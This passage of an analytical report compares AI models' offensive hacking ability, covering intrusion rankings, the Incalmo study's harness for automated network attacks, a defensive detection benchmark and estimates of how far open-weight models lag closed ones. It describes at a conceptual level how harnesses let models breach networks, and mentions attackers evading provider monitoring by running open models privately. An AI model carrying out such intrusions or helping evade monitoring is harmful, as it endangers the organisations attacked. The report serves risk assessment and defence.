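Sonnet 5 placed 15th in Booz Allen's original ranking, which the firm has since revised. A later edition of the report reprints the first version unchanged and includes an addendum on new models, whose results replace the old rankings where noted. By 28 October, the online version, *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), covered 30 models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first and took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a stolen login.

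GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model that people can run on their own computers, entered Booz Allen's ranking in seventh place. Its intrusion score was 70, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model in the original ranking. The top American score was 86 in both rankings, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 39 points to 16. Booz Allen still ran every model without a harness, or supporting software, so a harness cannot account for the change. GLM-5.3-Flash achieved unaided much of the gain that the firm had attributed to a harness in Sonnet 5's case.

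The top score stayed at 86, which also suggests that the intrusion test is close to its ceiling. Opus 5 won every attempt, yet no American model scored higher than Mythos had in the first edition. This is another reason to be cautious about describing Sonnet 5 as "rivalling" Mythos.

Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack when Booz Allen lacked special access from their developers, and the firm marks such models in its table. A model's position in the index can therefore reflect its provider's restrictions as well as its skill.

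### Smaller models on multi-machine networks

Published experiments that test the parts of a harness separately are more informative. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which the model chooses from a short list of high-level tasks, such as scanning a network, and other software carries them out. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with known flaws and no defenders. Each system had five attempts per network, with up to 75 minutes per attempt.

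With the system, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 obtained at least one valuable target, such as a key machine or a sensitive file, in at least one of five attempts on 37 of the 40 networks. The same model working directly from a command line did so on 3. With the system, Sonnet 4 succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, but it obtained every valuable target on only 9, even counting all five attempts together.

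On a subset of ten networks, smaller models with the system succeeded on 9, while larger models without it succeeded on 2. On a network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, Anthropic's small Haiku 3.5 with the system took the data from every database, while the larger Sonnet 4 without it took one file. Singer and colleagues conclude that abstractions, their term for the level at which the model gives its orders, mattered more than model size.

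These smaller models were cheaper hosted ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none could be downloaded and run on one machine. Singer and colleagues also tried open models but got meaningful results only from closed ones. In their tests without the system, DeepSeek and Llama 3 failed to follow instructions or run commands correctly. Open models have improved a lot since then, but the result shows that a model needs some minimum ability before a harness can help it.

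The study cannot show whether weaker models gain more from the system than stronger ones, because nearly every model scored close to zero without it. With it, the ten closed models all scored near the top of the scale, succeeding on between 6 and 9 networks.

It is more useful for working out which part of the system accounted for its performance, because the team removed the parts one at a time and repeated the tests on the ten networks.

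| What the model had | Networks with at least one success, of 10 |
|---|---|
| High-level tasks and a queryable record of the network | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| High-level tasks only | 1 to 5 fewer |
| The record and a set of 19 basic actions | none, with any of the ten models |

The record stores what the attack has found so far, so the model does not have to keep every command's output in its context. Singer and colleagues had seen that output pile up in the unaided runs, and in one run a single command returned more than 30,000 characters. The record alone produced no successes, which suggests that lost plans were not the main problem, but it did help models that also had the high-level tasks.

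The high-level tasks could have helped by giving the model reliable ways to do things it would often have got wrong. They also reduced the number of decisions it had to make, which gives an unreliable model fewer chances to fail.

In another experiment, the team kept the high-level tasks but replaced the ordinary software that carried them out with copies of a model, Sonnet 3.5. The planner still had a short chain of decisions to make, and the copies divided the work between them. When copies carried out all five tasks, the attack failed on all three networks tested. When a copy replaced the software for only one task, such as moving between machines, the attack could still succeed on all three.

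So dividing the work among copies of the same model was not enough, and much of the success depended on software that performed the steps correctly. The result also fits the fact that a model can seem competent at most tasks individually and still fail when it has to complete all of them in sequence. The evidence is limited, though, because the team saved money by allowing each copy only ten interactions per task, and some may have run out before they could succeed.

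The team found both kinds of failure in its logs of the unaided runs. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of attempted tasks had nothing to do with the attack, which looks like poor planning. In 6% to 41% of cases, the model chose the right task but carried it out wrongly, which looks like missing skill. A traditional attack program with more than 1,000 built-in actions, but no language model directing it, made little progress either. The system succeeded by having a model decide what to do next and reliable software carry it out.

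### More turns on a defensive task

A turn limit is one of the simplest parts of a harness to change. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, measured how much the limit affects scores on CTI-REALM, a benchmark of defensive work. In each of its 50 tasks, a model reads intelligence reports about an attack, works out which logs would have recorded it, queries those logs and writes a rule to detect it. The rule and its query account for 65% of the score.

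The benchmark normally stops a model after 70 messages, and a model that reaches the limit scores zero, even for the parts of the task it completed. Garg and colleagues raised the limit to 300 for the 26 models they ran, 19 of them open, and no model reached it.

| Model | Access | Score (maximum 1) at the higher limit | Cost of all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | open | 0.74 | $2 |
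| Kimi K3 | open | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok 4.6 | closed | 0.71 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 0.69 | $50 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | open, small | 0.68 | $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 0.68 | at least $9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open | 0.63 | $1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | closed | 0.63 | $31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open, small | 0.34 | $3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | open, small | 0.27 | $0.51 |

The best open models matched the best closed ones, and a model that fits on one workstation processor came close. The order of the top models means little, since a second run of GLM-5.3-Flash, done entirely at the higher limit, scored 0.70 and would have put it third.

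Under the old message limit, the best open model, Kimi K3, had already matched GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 0.69 to Sol's 0.68, a difference well within the margin of error. Raising the limit mainly showed that much cheaper open models could do as well. DeepSeek V4 Flash had run out of messages on 12 of its 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when it could finish them.

Those two figures imply that DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged about 0.67 on the 38 tasks it finished under the old limit, and about 0.46 on the other 12 once it had enough time. The estimate is rough because the two scores come from separate runs, but it suggests that the model was mostly slow on those 12 tasks rather than unable to do them, since it did about two-thirds as well on them as on the rest.

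Allowing more turns did not fix the weakest models' failures. In 36% of its tasks, gpt-oss-20b never wrote a query that returned anything. A higher turn limit gives a model more attempts, but it does not make the model better at writing queries.

The benchmark also gives some models inflated scores, because it grades the results a model pastes into its answer and never runs the detection query the model submits. Garg and colleagues ran the submitted queries and compared the events those queries found with the correct ones. Grok 4.6 then led with 0.78, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.75. The median open model scored 0.57 and the median closed model 0.71, partly because the open group includes many more small models. Open models had therefore caught up with closed models only at the top. Language models also determined 27.5% of the original score. All three judges were open-weight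 models, including GLM-5.3-Flash, but removing it from the panel left its own score unchanged to two decimal places.

Sonnet 5 scored within 0.06 of Opus 5 on this test, which requires many dependent steps. This is a further reason to doubt that a lack of persistence caused Sonnet 5's poor result on the Cyber Weapon Index. The two tasks are quite different, but a model that can keep track of its progress here probably wouldn't lose track so early in an intrusion.

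How well a model does defensive work is only indirect evidence of how well it can hack. Writing detection rules requires reading, searching and careful queries, which an attacker also needs, but it does not require an exploit or a way past a security control. If a query returns nothing, the model has used one message and can try another. In a real network, a failed exploit can crash the target or alert someone. The model also starts with reports that describe what to look for, so it does not have to discover the attack route itself.

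The tasks are also much shorter than a network attack. The models processed 10 to 62 million tokens over all 50 tasks, or about 0.2 to 1.2 million per task. No model has finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. The results make it unlikely that the best open models have a general problem staying on task over a hundred or so messages, but they are weak evidence of how the models would do in an attack more than 20 times as long.

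### Who gains most

Apart from Sonnet 5, there is little evidence that harnesses help weak models most. Nordio and Lotto's two-copy system, which kept each copy's record short, slightly helped the stronger of their two small models but not the weaker one. On ExploitBench, OpenAI's own harness noticeably helped GPT-5.5, while a harness that prompted models to keep going did little for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. AISI likewise found that newer models gain more from larger token budgets than older ones.

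One reason may be that a model needs skill to use the help. In *Incalmo*, Singer and colleagues often saw a model take one valuable target and stop instead of asking the system which other routes remained. Three networks required one scan from outside and another from inside. Every attempt on them failed because the model did not seem to understand that the second scan could show something new, a problem that a better record of the first scan would not have solved.

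The prediction also works best for failures that software can detect. A harness can easily detect a command error and prompt another try. Detecting that a model has spent hours on the wrong machine is much harder, because each command may have worked. For that, the harness needs a judge that can recognize progress, and the judge is usually another model with its own weaknesses.

Attack software is most limited when an attack requires skills that nobody has put into software yet. Singer and colleagues tested only known flaws, for which reliable tools already exist. In Booz Allen's test, which used an unreported flaw, only Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it. Another leading model examined the right component but judged it safe. A harness could have sent that model back to look again, but the model would still have had to recognise its mistake. Attack software faces the same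 limit on a network like Zero Energy, where the attacker has to work out a new way through.

Many real attacks don't require anything that new. The attackers who breached Equifax got in through a flaw that had been public for two months, then found passwords stored in plain text and used them to reach the databases. For a target like that, an expert can build nearly all the skill needed into the harness in advance, so the model only has to decide what to do next. *Incalmo* suggests that even the cheaper closed models of 2025 could make those decisions on a network with no defenders.

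## How many months behind

Most published estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind frontier closed models at hacking. The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and tests, and partly because organisations calculate the gap differently.

### Epoch's cyber index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and publishes a version for hacking. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the hacking version, the highest of any open-weight model. Among closed models, GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165. Mantell and Stewart concluded that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones. On the general index, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models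 by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported in May that the gap had averaged only four months since January.

Hacking therefore looks like a particular weakness of open models, but part of the difference comes from how Epoch counted. It measured the six to seven months back from late October, when the estimate came out, and a lag measured that way grows by a month every month until a better open model appears. AISI measures from the frontier model's release to the open model's. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, between four and five months after GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, so by AISI's method GLM-5.3's lag is close to the general gap.

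The index relies on a simple formula, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's ability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises with ability. Epoch first estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope from many models' results. With those fixed, it then finds the ability that best fits each model's scores on the cyber tests alone. Finally, it rescales the ability estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

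The general index contains almost no hacking tests, so Epoch added 34 for the cyber version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an earlier version that had about 15.

| What the tests measure | Benchmarks in the June 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Puzzles and other narrow skills | AISI's four levels of narrow tasks, Cybench, InterCode-CTF, part of NYU CTF Bench, NL2Bash (turning instructions into commands) |
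| Finding or exploiting flaws | CyberGym, CVE-Bench, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, XBOW's web exploits, SCONE-Bench (405 blockchain contracts) |
| Whole attacks | AISI's two ranges, OpenAI's 15 ranges, CyScenarioBench |
| Defence | CTI-REALM |

The formula for estimating ability weights every benchmark result equally, whether the benchmark covers 1,507 flaws or one network. Most of the benchmarks test shorter work than a whole attack, so a model that is good at exploits and puzzles but poor at long intrusions can still score high. The index is therefore a poor test of the claim that open models lag most on long attacks.

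It may also rest on few results for GLM-5.3. Several of the tests belong to OpenAI, Anthropic or XBOW, which have mostly published scores for closed models. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3's score could be too high if it depends mainly on public benchmarks, because Irregular found that the model often relied on memorized code when looking for known flaws.

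The lag in months is more robust than the gap in points. Epoch scales the cyber scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether hacking ability is improving faster than other skills. The scaling does not change which model scores higher, so it does not affect the lag in months. It does change how many points separate GLM-5.3 from the leaders, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 171.

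Models with the same lag in months can also differ greatly in ability. Closed models gained eight points in about a month, from GPT-5.4 in early March to Mythos Preview in early April. If GLM-5.3 had scored 165 instead of 160, it would still have been just under five months behind the first closed model to reach its level. Index points are also imprecise. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

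### Z.ai's own results

Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 suggest a shorter lag on CyberGym and a similar one on ExploitBench. On CyberGym, the model scored higher than Fable 5, which was available by mid-June, so GLM-5.3 would be about two and a half months behind at most. On ExploitBench, it scored close to Mythos Preview, so the lag was a little under five months.

The CyberGym figure is the less reliable of the two. Epoch suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, because its instructions do not make clear that a model must use only the flaw described. Anthropic reported that frontier models could crash the programs at least 95% of the time when any flaw counted. Epoch therefore treats 95% as the highest achievable score, but thinks the true maximum is probably lower. When scores are this close to the maximum, a less capable model can match the leader's score.

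GLM-5.3 improved most in coding and cybersecurity in Z.ai's own tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's general index, seven points above GLM-5.2 and three below Opus 5. That put it close to the best closed models in general ability, but it was still well behind them on ExploitBench.

### CAISI's 400-point scale

CAISI places models on a scale where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1, and a model 400 points higher has odds of 10, or about a 91% chance. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by about 3.2, and a 100-point lead by about 1.8.

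| Weaker model's chance | Chance with 100 more points | Chance with 200 more points | Chance with 400 more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 64% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

The scale uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. It can compare models that took different tests, provided the tests overlap enough. For example, CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on its CTF-Archive benchmark (32%) from a subset of the tasks. Epoch uses a similar curve, but its benchmarks have different slopes, so a ten-point gap on its scale can mean a small difference in scores on one benchmark and a large one on another.

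CAISI's reports show how the gap changed but do not give a continuous series of lags. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from November 2025, CAISI published success rates on two hacking benchmarks but no lag in months. CVE-Bench, in the table, consists of 40 web applications with known flaws for the model to exploit.

| Model | Access | Released | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 65.6% | 73.5% |
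| Opus 4 | closed | May 2025 | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss | open | August 2025 | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | November 2025 | 50.5% | 40.0% |

Kimi K2 Thinking came out five and a half months after Opus 4 and still scored lower on both Cybench and CVE-Bench, so it was more than five and a half months behind. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, beat Opus 4 on Cybench only two and a half months after Opus 4 came out, but scored far below it on CVE-Bench. With so few tests, the choice of benchmark can change the estimated lag by months.

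The gap had shrunk by June 2026, when GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking on CAISI's scale. That was a lag of four months, compared with six months in overall ability. Epoch's headline figures instead suggest a longer lag in hacking than in general ability.

CAISI may find a longer lag partly because it uses some private tests of general ability. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, they scored 75% and 81%. On Artificial Analysis's index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). That is little more than half of CAISI's overall lag for the same model. *How far behind are open models*, a separate analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understate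 the gap by almost a factor of two.

Some testers run open models through outside providers, which can make the models perform worse and exaggerate the gap on private tests. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on both CAISI's public hacking tests and AISI's private ones, so there is no sign that the public tests overstated its hacking ability.

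Two weeks after the GLM-5.2 report, UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the newest US models, again without giving a lag in months. They based this on ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone, so the uncertainty interval is wider than for other models. The estimate may also be too low, because this form of item response theory gives each model a single ability score, and Kimi K3 did much better at reproducing flaws and attacking a network than at building browser exploits. By its average on "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 was a little over five months behind.

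### Hacking ability in hours

Scores on Epoch's and CAISI's scales have no everyday meaning. Time horizons use a similar curve, but they measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes METR's version as item response theory with human time added, so it measures a model's ability in minutes or hours.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied the method to 291 hacking tasks with help from ten security professionals. The tasks came from benchmarks such as Cybench, NYU CTF Bench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, according to *Import AI 452*. With two million tokens per task, the best closed models of early 2026, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% time horizon of a little over three hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that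 the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that open models lagged by 5.7 months, based on the result for GLM-5, which was released in February 2026.

The lag equals the recent doubling time, so if closed models improved steadily along the trend, GLM-5's horizon should have been about half theirs, or roughly an hour and a half.

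GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or about 1.8 doublings, when the researchers raised its budget from two million to ten million tokens. At 5.7 months per doubling, that increase equals about ten months of progress, considerably more than the lag between GLM-5 and the closed models. Giving a closed model ten million tokens and an open one two million could therefore make a six-month lag look like a 16-month one.

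The gain from extra tokens is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed and kept its earlier successes, so the model might have solved some of them on a second try even with the original budget. We also can't learn much about open models from the larger budget unless they get it too. If GLM-5 gained less from extra tokens than GPT-5.3 Codex, as AISI's results for older models suggest it might, its lag would be longer at ten million tokens.

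Horizons from different studies are harder to compare than lags. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) describes his earlier study, which used five benchmarks and found that the best models in mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, not three hours. Most of the difference probably comes from differences between the tests. Peters lists giving models only one attempt per task as one of the limitations of his earlier study.

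### From months to ability

AISI's estimates of the lag fell from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, because a month matters more when closed models improve faster. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *D* months and an open model is *L* months behind, the closed models can complete tasks longer by a factor of:

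factor = 2^(L/D)

AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 6.5 months means the closed model can complete tasks about 2.6 times as long as the open model can (2^(6.5/4.7)). If the open model could complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time, the closed model could complete tasks of about two hours and 36 minutes at the same success rate.

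| Estimate | Lag in months | Doubling time in months | Factor in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | 8 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| AISI, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | 4.7 | 2.4 to 4.4 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Lyptus, GLM-5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 in October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 4.7 | 2.4 to 2.8 |

The first two rows use the same lag but different estimates of how fast closed models were improving. With AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months per doubling, the gap in ability did not shrink between 2025 and 2026. The later estimate of 4.7 months covers the whole period from late 2024, so it is probably the better choice for 2025 as well, and it implies that open models closed some of the gap.

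The doubling time is uncertain, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is removed from AISI's data. A 6.5-month lag then corresponds to a 2.5- to 3.0-fold difference in task length. The bigger problem is that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend, so a formula that assumes steady growth understates the newest closed models' lead in task length.

An open model whose time horizon is 2.6 times shorter than a closed model's also trails it by much more on long tasks than on short ones. Under Ord's original assumption that the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, a closed model that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would succeed 93% of the time on one-hour tasks. The open model would succeed 84% of the time on one-hour tasks but only 16% of the time on ten-hour ones. Ord later found that risk falls during a task, so the drop on long tasks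 is probably less steep. Still, the same lag in months can look minor on short puzzles and severe on a long intrusion, even if the open model has no special difficulty with long tasks.

### Models on one processor

The estimates from AISI, CAISI, Lyptus and Epoch are for large open models and do not apply to models that fit on one graphics processor. For smaller models, there are only a few individual comparisons. Zhuo and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model matched a closed model released about ten months earlier on three sets of CTF challenges. Both sizes of gpt-oss fit on one processor, and CAISI's results imply a lag of at most two and a half months on Cybench but a longer one on CVE-Bench.

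For general ability, Epoch AI scored gpt-oss-120b at 140.8. OpenAI's closed o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 141.6, so gpt-oss-120b was at least six months behind. The interval around gpt-oss-120b's score, 135 to 148, is wide enough to change that lag by many months. None of these comparisons can replace a study that tracks the best model that runs on a single processor over time, using the same hacking tests.

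### What release dates leave out

Published lags are measured from the date a developer releases or announces a closed model, but the model existed before then. Epoch's data include an early internal version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that was weaker than the April release. A developer's best internal model may be well ahead of anything outsiders have tested. If so, the lag between what closed and open developers can build is longer than the published figures.

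Versions of the same model can also differ in ability. The early version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested first, completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, while the version that Anthropic released to its partners in April completed it in six. AISI warns that its estimates can change noticeably with a newer version of the same model, so a measured lag depends partly on which version the evaluator tested.

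The time defenders have to prepare also depends on their access to frontier models. If an open model matched Mythos Preview in late August, the Project Glasswing partners had almost five months with that ability before attackers could use it without supervision. Companies outside the programme had no such period with Mythos Preview itself. LRQA's *UK Cyber FY26 The Defenders Window Threat Intelligence Report* divides defenders into three groups: about 50 firms in Project Glasswing, thousands of verified defenders in a less restricted programme, and everyone else, who use public models and open-source software. LRQA sells security services, so it has an interest in persuading companies to act.

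The end of the lag is just as uncertain, because attackers do not all adopt a model on the day its weights appear. CAISI compared first-month downloads from Hugging Face and found that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Downloads are a crude measure, since a criminal group needs only one copy, but they show that adoption varies widely. A large model also needs expensive hardware, and an attacker may spend weeks adapting it to their tools.

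### Is the lag a preparation window?

LRQA uses the term "defenders' window" for what AISI calls preparation time, and considers its length uncertain. LRQA says the window depends partly on weaker attackers still learning to use the tools they already have.

Defenders seem to have used the time before an open model caught up with Mythos Preview to find and publish many more serious vulnerabilities than usual. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations, and the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect extra spending as much as a better model, because Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models.

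But after a flaw is published, customers still have to install the repair, and attackers can use the repair to work out where the flaw was. Open models are already good at reproducing flaws from a description. An organisation that takes a year to update its systems could therefore be at greater risk after the window than before it, especially from flaws that defenders found during it.

Others doubt that the danger begins when an open model is released. RAND had Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available coding tool, attempt a set of CTF challenges using prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, describes a report that one hacker used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. If attackers can already misuse closed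 models like this, they have little need to wait for an open model of equal ability.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that closed services still constrained attackers, who had to hide their intentions from a company that could watch them. He thinks GLM-5.2 removed this constraint because an attacker can run it privately on eight data-centre processors and should easily be able to train it to accept any request. He considers this more urgent than the arrival of a stronger but monitored model.

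The disagreement depends largely on how much monitoring deters attackers. It evidently did not deter the hacker who attacked 14 companies, but one case does not show how many others it did deter. If monitoring stops most attackers, the release of an open model matters a great deal, even when it is weaker than the closed ones. If monitoring stops few, it is better to date the danger from when a capable closed model becomes publicly available, and defenders have less time than the lag between closed and open models suggests.

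How long defenders have before open models catch up also depends on the attack. Lawfare judged that open models could not yet run completely automated campaigns but already helped experts work faster and find vulnerabilities. It published this when Kimi K2.7 was new, before Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten runs. An expert who needs help with single steps could use open models well before they can reliably complete a whole attack alone. For defenders facing such an expert, the four-month lag on narrow tasks is a better guide than the seven-month lag on ranges.
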